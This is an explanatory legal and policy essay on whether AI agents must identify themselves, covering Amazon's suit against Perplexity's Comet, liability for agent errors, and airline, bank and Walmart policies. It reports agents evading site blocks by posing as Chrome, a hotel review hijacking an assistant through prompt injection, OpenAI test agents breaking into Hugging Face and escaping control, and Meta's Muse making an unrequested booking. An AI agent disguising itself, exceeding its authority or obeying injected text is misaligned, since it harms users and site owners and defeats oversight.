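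Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the user-agent string, and allow them only on public pages, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity launched Comet anyway and chose not to identify the Assistant's visits in the user-agent string. Amazon alleged in its complaint that Comet sent Google Chrome's string instead, according to HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence.

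Amazon could still recognise the Assistant some of the time. It first blocked the Assistant, then accused Perplexity of disguising it to get around the block. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes court papers in which Amazon describes how its engineers built a "digital fingerprint" of Comet from network traffic and browser data.

Amazon raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive in September 2025 and sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October. Perplexity replied with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation". On 4 November Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute.

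On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She relied on a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In that case, a social media company called Power Ventures had kept using Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held that it needed Facebook's permission too. Chesney reasoned that Perplexity likewise needed Amazon's permission, whatever Amazon's customers had agreed to. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

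### "A tool, not a person"

On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously cancelled the injunction. To succeed under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The judges decided the case on the word "accessed". SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) summarises their reasoning, and McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes it at length:

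1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation.
2. However advanced the Assistant is, it is "a tool, not a person", so it can't itself access anything in the statute's sense.
3. Access means entering a computer system, as the US Supreme Court held in 2021.
4. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but that alone does not mean it has entered Amazon's servers.
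5. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The judges did not have to decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission. The Power Ventures court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had mostly discussed permission, so the new ruling leaves that decision in place.

The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in favour of the accused. The judges worried that under Amazon's reading, customers could face prosecution for helping Perplexity get into their own accounts. They reached the same result under the California statute, which defines access more broadly but, in their view, still requires asking which person caused the access. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. According to HaystackID, Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks the company claimed.

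The judges' treatment of Perplexity's servers is the most debatable part of their decision. Amazon argued that the Assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper and that Perplexity directs it. A customer may type one short sentence, after which Perplexity's model chooses which products to open and what to put in the basket. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address, but Safari doesn't choose the product. The judges' answer makes sense if the CFAA is about breaking into computers, because someone who gives a driver directions over the phone isn't driving the car. It is little help in deciding who should pay if the Assistant buys the wrong thing.

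Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful AI agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### Where the software runs

Suppose Ruth's travel assistant works in a browser on her laptop. The airline receives requests from her machine, as Amazon did from its customers' machines. If the travel agency moves the browser to its data centre, Ruth can give the same instruction and the assistant can make the same clicks with the same login, but the requests now come from the agency's computers. Under the August ruling, that could make the agency the party that accessed the site. The judges expressly left open whether a company could control its agent in a way that means the company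 itself gains access, and Ropes & Gray warns developers not to treat the decision as general permission. The question will come up often, because OpenAI's agent, for one, already uses its own virtual computer.

Wu, a former corporate lawyer, thinks location is a poor test and would ask whose task the agent was carrying out. Under Wu's proposal, courts would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's permission. A site could overcome the presumption by showing that the company behind the agent had used the session for its own purposes, for example by using Ruth's login to build the travel agency a database of the airline's fares. Wu draws on the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argues that people acting for an account holder have narrower rights than the holder and may use the account only on the holder's behalf.

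Proof is difficult under this test because the airline never sees Ruth's instruction and so can't easily distinguish her errand from the agency's side project. Wu replies that a site can examine the requests it receives and get the rest through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties must hand over evidence. But the airline might then have to sue before it could learn whether it had a good case.

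Amazon's lawsuit continues. In September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had removed parts of the amended suit but let claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling concerned one record and one design, so evidence that some version of Comet works differently could change the result.

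### What the ruling means for customers

The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its users accept. A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public data from LinkedIn did not count as unauthorised access, but a lower court later found that the scraping company, hiQ, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

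However, it is usually the customer who has accepted Amazon's terms. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where users stand if Perplexity is not responsible. According to HaystackID, Mike Masnick of Techdirt expects frustrated platforms to send users demand letters, as the record industry once did. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who use forbidden agents, but Wu found no sign in the court record that it has done so.

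Amazon could also sue for trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with someone's property. In California, the owner of a computer system generally has to show that the intruder impaired the system. Many agents making thousands of fare searches might impair a system, but a single shopper's assistant would not.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. An agent can bind the principal to a contract if the principal has allowed it (actual authority), or if something the principal did leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent has permission (apparent authority).

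Software doesn't fit this definition, because it can't agree to anything or owe anyone a duty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, therefore describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in a 2024 case about an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

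Electronic-transaction statutes apply the same idea to contracts. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which a national body of lawyers drafted in 1999. Under it, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The drafters wrote that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They also foresaw programs that learn and change their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the rule. A federal statute of 2000 is similar, but requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it binds.

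Treating the assistant purely as a tool could leave Ruth worse off than treating it as a human agent. If she told a human travel agent to spend no more than €400 and he spent €580, she would be bound only if the airline reasonably believed he had permission. If the law regards the assistant's purchase as her own act, her private limit may not matter. Courts could apply the rules on authority by analogy. The signed limits described earlier would then be valuable evidence, because an airline that had received a mandate for €400 could hardly claim to believe that Ruth had approved €580.

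The table shows rough starting points under US law for four causes of harm. The parties' contracts may change them, since deployers often limit their liability in their terms.

| Cause | Principal | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad instruction | Usually bound by the purchase, and liable for careless or unlawful instructions | Liable if it ignored an obvious error or danger | Rarely liable |
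| A fault in the design | Usually bound by the purchase, with a possible claim against the deployer | Liable if it broke its contract or tested the agent poorly | Liable for carelessness, or for a defective product where software counts as one |
| Manipulation by an outsider | Can argue that the purchase was not hers | Liable if it lacked reasonable protection | Liable if it carelessly left a known weakness open |
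| An act nobody intended | Probably bound if the act resembles what she asked for | Liable if it should have foreseen and prevented the act | Liable on the same basis, or regardless of care if a court applies strict liability |

### When the instruction was wrong

Suppose Ruth types July when she means June, and the assistant books a July flight. The airline can normally hold her to the booking. Contract law excuses one side's mistake mainly when the other side knew or should have known about it, and a July date looks normal.

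The 1999 act lets individuals cancel a purchase if they make an error while dealing with another party's program and the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must act promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. Airline websites usually show a confirmation page, which would defeat the claim, but in this case only the assistant saw the page. A court would have to decide whether showing it to Ruth's software gave her a chance to correct her error.

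Ruth might have a claim against the travel agency if the assistant should have noticed the problem, for instance because it had the letter showing that her father's hospital appointment in Oslo was in June. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, and nobody has settled how much checking a reasonable travel assistant should do. A principal who tells an agent to do something unlawful, such as defraud people by phone, is liable as if she had done it herself.

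### When the design was faulty

If the assistant had misread a correct date, Ruth's complaint would be against the companies behind it. Her simplest claim would be that the agency broke its contract to book the flight she requested. The agency could then try to recover the money from the software company, depending on their contract.

Ruth has no contract with the software company, so she would need to claim negligence or product liability. Negligence is a poor fit because US courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and an unusable ticket is such a loss. Under product liability, a seller can be liable for a defective product even if the buyer has no contract with the seller. For a design defect, US courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. For a shopping agent, an obvious alternative would be to require the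 user's approval before each payment.

Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. Florida's own suit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026, claims both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). That suit concerns what ChatGPT said to people, so even a win for Florida would not settle how the law treats an agent that sends requests to somebody else's computer.

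The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. People can claim compensation under it for injury, property damage and lost or corrupted personal data, but not for purely financial loss. Ruth could therefore claim if a faulty agent destroyed her family photographs, but not if it bought her the wrong ticket.

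### When an outsider manipulated the agent

In the earlier example, a hotel review with hidden instructions hijacked one of Ruth's sessions. The attacker is clearly at fault and liable for the damage, but may be impossible to find, so the dispute will usually be about who else should bear the loss.

The deployer and developer might argue that a criminal's act broke the chain of causation between their conduct and the harm. That argument generally fails if the crime was foreseeable and reasonable care included guarding against it. Prompt injection is a well-known attack, and developers have no complete defence against it. A court would therefore probably ask what precautions the companies took, such as restricting payments or separating web text from the user's instructions. A developer that warned the agency about the weakness would be in a better position than one that advertised the agent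 as secure.

Ruth's position is less certain. If the hijacked session bought a ticket, she would say the attacker bought it, while the airline would point to her login and her agent. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if another person made it without authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. An attacker who engineered the purchase could be that other person. If the assistant had malfunctioned, there would be no other person, because on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the assistant is a tool. The reasoning that protected users from Amazon's hacking theory could therefore weaken their position against a bank, although the judges limited it to the access question.

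### When nobody intended the act

A tool normally does what its user or maker set it to do, but Meta's Muse agent booked a non-refundable Airbnb that its user had neither requested nor approved. No attacker was involved, and Meta had presumably not designed the agent to do this.

Singapore's highest court dealt with an early version of this problem in 2020, in a dispute between the trading firm B2C2 and the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine. After a fault at the exchange, B2C2's software sold the cryptocurrency ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had made an obvious mistake. The court upheld the trades because the state of mind that mattered was that of B2C2's programmer, who had not known of any such mistake when he wrote the program. The court could rely on the programmer's state of mind because the program was deterministic (the same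 input always gave the same output) and a person had chosen the fallback price, whereas no programmer chose Muse's booking in that sense.

Legal scholars disagree about what should replace the missing intention. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Wu cites, think courts should judge whoever uses the software by an objective standard, comparing what the agent did with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the software or anyone else intended. The law professor Gabriel Weil would go further, making developers of the most dangerous systems liable for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care, as the law already does for blasting with explosives.

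Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is hard when the field has few agreed standards. But a careful company would pay as much as a careless one for the same accident, and small developers might not be able to get insurance. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company that AIs would act through and victims could sue. Victims would recover little, though, unless the company held enough money.

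### California v. OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in is the most serious known example of an agent doing something no user requested. KQED points out that OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to attack another company. OpenAI filled every role itself, from developer to user, so no customer could share the blame.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second alleges a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social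 value.

Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack, whereas the CFAA covers intentional access. The state argues instead that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in an insecure environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also uses OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, made over nearly a decade, against the company.

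The complaint also says that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This count comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean there were 80 confirmed attacks, but a history of similar incidents would make it harder to call the July break-in a surprise. In one June incident, OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

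OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This argument may help OpenAI show it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also suggests that the danger was foreseeable. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

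California wants court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack counted as one violation, the penalty would be $1.75 million per defendant. The state's suit would not compensate Hugging Face for the cost of the attack, so Hugging Face would have to claim that separately. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

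### What identification adds

Amazon lost the appeal even though it knew who made the Assistant and which customer account it was using. An honest user-agent string would have helped Amazon block the Assistant, but it would not have changed the judges' view that the customer was the one accessing the site. In the Hugging Face case, the two companies connected the attack with OpenAI within days, but a court may take years to decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

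To decide who was at fault, a court needs to know what happened during the agent's session. If an agent bought the wrong plane ticket, the user's instruction would show whether the user gave the wrong date. The text the agent read would show whether someone had planted a command in it. Similar errors in other customers' sessions would suggest a design fault. The airline has none of this evidence, but it can use the agent's ID to find out which company to ask and about which session.

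Getting the records can still be difficult, as HaystackID explains. Amazon can demand Perplexity's records through discovery because Perplexity is a party to the case. If Amazon sued a customer instead, the customer might have the chat history while Perplexity held the record of what the Assistant did. Perplexity would not be a party to that case, so a letter asking it to preserve its logs would not bind it. Amazon would generally need a subpoena, and US privacy law can prevent some providers from handing over the contents of communications without the account holder's consent. The logs might also expire during the dispute over access.

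Even if complete logs show that the agency's assistant paid without asking Ruth, a court must still decide whether a reasonable agency would have required her approval. The airline could also follow a wrong ID to an innocent customer, or a correct one to a deployer that had done everything a careful company would do.

Identification can affect fault in one way, by letting the harmed party give a warning. Once the airline tells the agency that session 7f41c9 is sending junk searches, the agency can no longer say it didn't know. If it does nothing and the searches continue, a claim of carelessness becomes much stronger. Power Ventures lost in 2016 because it continued after Facebook told it to stop. Shambaugh, the maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, had no identified operator to warn.

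## Why agents do or do not identify themselves

A service can warn an agent's operator only if the agent identifies itself, and the developer usually decides whether it does. The fullest survey of these decisions is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge compiled with colleagues at several other universities.

### What developers say about their agents

Staufer and colleagues used language models to search for candidates, found 95, and kept the 30 that met their criteria on 31 December 2025. Each had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming, act with little supervision, and be able to change things outside itself. It also needed either a prominent developer or a lot of public interest. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications, five are browser agents, and thirteen are platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

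Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields about each agent from documents, websites and demos, without testing how any agent behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented default of telling users or third parties that they are dealing with an AI. Seven agents had published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges, six imitated human visitors, and one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. For 16 agents, the researchers found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (puzzles that ask visitors to prove they are human) or how the agent reaches websites.

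The Index summarises the first of these counts as "most agents do not disclose their AI nature", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The researchers read documentation, so some of the 21 may identify themselves as AI even if no help page mentions it. Also, many of the 30 are business platforms, which generally leave disclosure to the companies that use them.

The six imitators are also a mixed group. An agent that works in a browser on the user's laptop looks like an ordinary visitor whether or not its developer intended it to, but some developers do intend it. Browser Use, for example, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". The true number of imitators could be higher, so the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) says "at least six".

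The survey predates the agents that caused most of the arguments in autumn 2026, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Google has also begun signing some requests since then, so ChatGPT Agent is no longer alone in doing so.

### Amazon and the cost of having a name

Amazon gave developers an early reason not to identify their agents. In August 2025 it added six more AI crawlers to its robots.txt file, including ones from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more*. The file already listed bots from Anthropic and Perplexity, as well as Google's Project Mariner agents. Because robots.txt blocks bots by name and works only on bots that follow it, the file had no effect on an agent that identified itself as Chrome.

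On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send email, fill in forms and shop. Amazon blocked it within weeks. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta's Muse shop its shelves* reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse off its site voluntarily, and Meta had declined. Amazon complained that Meta hadn't asked permission, that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and that it seemed to capture and store customers' credentials, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Meta replied that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

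Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that shopping applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Operating openly means that an agent identifies itself. Amazon refused to participate, and it could have blocked Muse on the first day if Muse had identified itself from the start.

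Amazon has its own agent that buys from other companies' sites. Amazon says the agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out. That is a weaker rule than the one it applied to Meta, which it expected to ask for permission in advance. Amazon also has a reason to refuse even an agent that identifies itself honestly. Its advertising business, which Modern Retail puts at $56 billion, depends on people looking at its pages.

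Other sites block AI agents as a group. Since 15 September, new websites on Cloudflare have by default blocked AI agents on pages with ads while admitting search crawlers, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026). Owners can change this setting, but while it is on, it most affects the agents that Cloudflare can recognise, including those that sign their requests.

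### United's reasons for its ban

When United Airlines banned outside agents on 11 November, it said that people who share their login with an assistant may expose sensitive information, and that the assistant may make unintended purchases, change the account or spend frequent-flyer miles. United also said that some steps need a human. At check-in, for instance, passengers have to acknowledge that their bags contain no explosives or other prohibited items.

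United's new terms require an automated agent to have the airline's written permission before it uses the website or app. Agents may not make, change or service tickets, even under a traveller's supervision. The rule also covers travel agencies and booking sites. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, United says it will cancel without notice any bookings that break the rule, but will honour those made before the ban.

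The stated reasons don't fully explain a ban this broad. The check-in rule is a good reason to keep agents out of check-in but has little to do with buying a seat. United could largely remove the danger of shared passwords by issuing limited, OAuth-style tokens. The ban also covers agents that wait for the traveller to approve each step, which are unlikely to make unintended purchases.

United's commercial reasons fit better. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said at an event in Chicago, "I don't want to create another middleman." The analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that flight searches cost airlines money and that United probably wants to avoid paying for a surge of searches by bots.

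United hasn't explained how it will recognise an agent's booking that arrives through another company, according to news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung*. Ruth could lose her father's seat if her travel agency told United that its assistant had made the booking. If the agency said nothing, United might never find out. The penalty falls on the passenger, who may lose miles as well as the ticket, and not on the company that decided whether the agent should identify itself.

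### Banks and the customer's password

Banks have a stronger security argument, because an agent that can move money can do much more damage. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab said they would not let outside agents log in with customers' passwords and act in their accounts, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Schwab's chief executive said the firm was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money.

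The banks could lose money even if every agent works as intended. An economist at the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could automatically move savings from checking accounts paying about 0.1 percent to alternatives paying between 3.3 and 5 percent. One estimate put the cost to banks at $47 billion a year.

Wells Fargo allows agents at the customer's risk. Under terms that took effect on 24 November, it treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan's new agreement, effective from January 2027, has a similar clause, so a customer whose agent gets past the bank's block may have to bear the loss. These clauses let the banks treat an agent's mistake as the customer's own, which gives them less reason to find out whether an agent was involved. But the clauses do not replace a log that distinguishes the agent's actions from the customer's, and courts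 may not always enforce them.

### What Walmart offers in return for a name

Walmart also had trouble with unidentified agents when its human-verification checks interrupted Muse as it shopped for Walmart's customers. Walmart said it hadn't intended this. Zillow, the property site, has also admitted that its defences against scraping sometimes catch agents it permits. Reliable identification would help such sites, as well as the agents' developers and users.

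On 21 October Walmart announced a gateway that lets agents connect directly to its systems. Customers give each agent its own profile inside their Walmart account, much like adding an authorised user to a credit card, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. They can require approval for every purchase or let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50 or $200. The agent's purchases appear separately from the customer's. CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* adds that agents can't see card data and that Walmart can block any agent that breaks its rules.

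The gateway is the clearest case so far of a service that gives agents a privilege for identifying themselves. Muse began using it in late November, in an invitation-only test. Agents using the gateway may pay without asking again if they stay within the customer's limits. Outside it, Walmart requires a person to approve every agent's purchase, according to etailment's *Walmart* (2026).

The drawback for shoppers is that Walmart decides which products it sends back and in what order. It hasn't said whether any are paid placements, as Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* points out. In the article's test of nine models, which did not include Muse, the models bought an obviously fake bargain 65 percent of the time when it was listed first and 34 percent of the time when it was anywhere else. An unidentified agent clicking through the website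 would at least see the same page a person sees.

### Airlines and travel sites that let agents in

In October, Delta said it had no integration that let outside agents book on its website. Within weeks, after United's ban, it said it would support some interactions with assistants that authenticate themselves properly.

Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told Bloomberg that the airline can identify agents when they arrive and will answer their questions about fares. "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is," he said (Shaikh, *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take 'Nuanced' Approach to AI Agents*). There is some reason to doubt that Delta can reliably identify agents, since Cloudflare's detection caught only one of the seven that Wang and colleagues tried.

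Expedia and Booking are working with OpenAI, according to CNA. These companies earn money by bringing travellers to airlines and hotels, so an assistant that sends them customers threatens them less than it threatens an airline trying to sell directly, though it could also replace them. Southwest cooperates in part, letting people search its flights in ChatGPT but sending them to its own website to pay.

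Some services charge agents for access. Yelp admits them only through a paid data-licensing programme, according to UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*, which relays reporting by The Verge. Yelp therefore has a commercial reason to want agents to identify themselves, since it can't bill an agent it can't identify.

Meta, which Amazon accused of hiding its agent, has also helped write a protocol for agents to announce themselves. It developed the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, with the customer-service software company Sierra. An agent starts on a company's website, where it finds out what the company offers agents, according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*. It can begin as a guest, for example to ask about a returns policy. If the task needs an account, the customer signs in and chooses whether the agent may only read or also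 make changes.

PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra's Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports that OpenAI, Visa and 33 other organisations have joined Poppy as design partners, and that only 23 percent of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI. Descope, which sells login software, already offers to handle Poppy's first draft for businesses. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) gives the alternatives to such a scheme as blocking the agent or letting it pose as the customer. Descope has a product to sell, but Amazon and the banks faced much the same choice. Poppy makes identification easier but doesn't oblige a company to admit an agent it has identified.

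### When giving a name pays

A simple calculation separates the motives. Suppose finishing a task is worth *V* to the user. Services turn away a named agent with probability *p*, and those that admit it offer an extra benefit *b*, such as fewer CAPTCHAs or permission to pay unattended. A service catches an unnamed agent with probability *q*, in which case the task fails and the user also loses *L*, perhaps through a cancelled ticket or a closed account. On average, an agent that gives its name is worth (1 − *p*)(*V* + *b*) to its user, and one that does not is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qL*.

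Let *V* be €10, *b* €2, *q* one in ten and *L* €20. These numbers are invented only to show how the variables interact.

| Policy toward named agents | Value of giving a name | Value of staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses all of them | €0 | €7 |
| Refuses half | €6 | €7 |
| Refuses one in twenty | €11.40 | €7 |

With these numbers, an agent does better to identify itself if services refuse fewer than about 42 percent of the agents that do. Better detection and harsher penalties raise that threshold, but they can't make identification worthwhile at a service that refuses every outside agent. If such a service caught more than a third of the agents that don't identify themselves, an agent could expect to lose by calling without a name and would do best to stay away. Amazon and United may want agents to stay away.

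The developer may see the choice differently, because the user bears the loss *L*. A developer that ignored the user's losses would value silence at €9 and would have the agent name itself only if services refused fewer than a quarter of named agents. Ruth might want her assistant to declare itself at United, or at least to warn her that it won't, while the travel agency mainly wants to complete the booking.

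Developers do face some risks of their own when their agents don't identify themselves, including lawsuits and lost partnerships. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity reduced the legal risk by weakening the hacking claim against developers whose agents run in the user's browser. Partnerships still give developers a reason to identify their agents. Meta, for example, has agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, and needs them to trust Muse.

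A developer can have its agent identify itself on some sites and not others. Muse goes through a gateway at Walmart and, by Amazon's account, browsed Amazon without identifying itself. Developers can just as easily turn request signing on or off for each site, so a count of agents that can sign requests will overstate how many do so where agents are unwelcome.

A service benefits from agents identifying themselves when it plans to do more than refuse them. It can settle disputes more easily, give agents a lower spending limit than people, or charge for access. Refusing all agents is simpler, and at present it loses a service little business. In the week of Halloween, agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides out of the 320 million trips and deliveries Uber handled, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. That is about one in 635,000. At Booking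 Holdings, traffic from language models accounts for less than 1 percent of room nights, according to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*.

Those figures may be too low, since a company can't easily count an agent that logs in as a customer. Still, the figures suggest that United gave up very few sales. That would change if agents brought in a tenth of bookings and a competitor accepted them.

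### How websites came to encrypt their pages

The web has been through one similar change. In the early 2010s, most web pages travelled unencrypted, so anyone between the site and the reader could see or alter them. Encryption cost site owners money and effort, and mostly protected somebody else. Several things then happened within a few years:

- In 2014 Google began giving encrypted sites a small advantage in its search results.
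- In 2015 Let's Encrypt began issuing its free certificates.
- In 2017 Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

Browser makers also limited some new features, such as access to the user's location, to encrypted pages. Sites lost visitors and functions if they did not switch to encryption, and switching had almost no drawbacks.

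Companies could copy much of this for agents. Free keys and ready-made software would make signing cheaper and easier, and services could offer signed agents higher request limits, as Walmart offers unattended checkout to agents in its gateway. Cloudflare and a few other security companies handle traffic for enough websites to play the role that Chrome played. Letting signed agents through by default would probably increase adoption more than further specifications would.

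Unlike encrypting a website, signing an agent's requests can get the agent refused. Browsers had no reason to reject a page for being encrypted, but a shop that receives a signed request learns that the visitor is an agent, and it may not want agents. Encryption also helped the first site that adopted it, because browsers already knew how to handle it. The first agent to sign gains nothing from services that don't check signatures, and services that do check may block it.

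The order in which Chrome acted is still a useful guide. It began with passwords and payment cards, where a mistake could do serious harm, and waited until the following year to cover ordinary reading.

### What governments and standards bodies are doing

Most official work on agent identity is advice. The US standards agency NIST received roughly 650 responses to its February 2026 concept paper and has published a summary of them. The ten tenets that Booth presented in October are part of the same effort. NIST cannot impose a fine when a shopping agent hides its identity. Its guidance becomes binding when federal agencies must follow it or a purchaser writes it into a contract.

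The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has a focus group on trust and identity. Focus groups explore a subject and pass their findings to the ITU's permanent study groups. Even a finished ITU recommendation is voluntary until a country puts it into national law.

The FIDO Alliance's rules for purchases by agents will apply only to firms that adopt them. But a payment network can require firms that handle its cards to follow a technical standard. A merchant that did not comply could lose the ability to take payments, so a private standard may affect what firms do more than NIST's advice does.

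China has a national standard on connecting agents, alongside the proposed central platform for looking them up. Most of the country's national standards are recommended rather than mandatory, but a regulator could still require compliance with a recommended standard by referring to it in its rules.

Estonia plans to create identities for agents. Its residents already sign documents with state-issued digital identities, so it could connect an agent to a person or company whose identity the state has checked. Nobody has to follow the plan until it becomes law, and an Estonian register would not by itself cover agents run from outside the country.

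The most relevant binding rule, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, doesn't cover an agent's background calls to a website.

US banking law might give agents a stronger reason to identify themselves. A 2024 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would have made banks share customers' account data, without charge, with third parties the customers had authorised. Bank trade groups sued, a federal court suspended enforcement, and the first compliance date, in April 2026, passed without effect. The bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August and hasn't published it. National Law Review suggests that if the revised rule confirms a permissioned interface as the approved route to the data, banks could treat an AI agent as an authorised third party that has to use that interface.

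The rule would require agents to identify themselves and banks to deal with them, two obligations that the voluntary schemes keep separate. It would lower *p* in the calculation above, which no signature standard can do. Banks might be allowed to charge a fee, which would weaken the effect.

### Where a duty to identify is best justified

A law requiring every agent to give a name on every request would help Amazon and United more than it would help anyone harmed by an agent. It would also burden people who run their own software and researchers whose tests depend on looking like ordinary visitors. The case for requiring a name is much stronger for particular acts where someone else can lose something substantial and the name adds little to what the transaction already reveals.

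Large payments fit both conditions. The payer's bank already knows who the customer is, so recording that an agent made the purchase takes away little privacy, and a disputed payment is hard to sort out without that record. Payment companies could enforce much of this. Stripe says that Muse can pay with a customer's saved payment method at more than a million businesses, and that elsewhere it gets a single-use card limited to the approved purchase. The company that issues such a card knows it is for an agent and could tell the merchant. An agent that typed in Ruth's ordinary card number would escape this check, so a sensible rule would also require large developers to send the label themselves. It would also add up small purchases so that nobody could avoid the threshold by splitting a payment.

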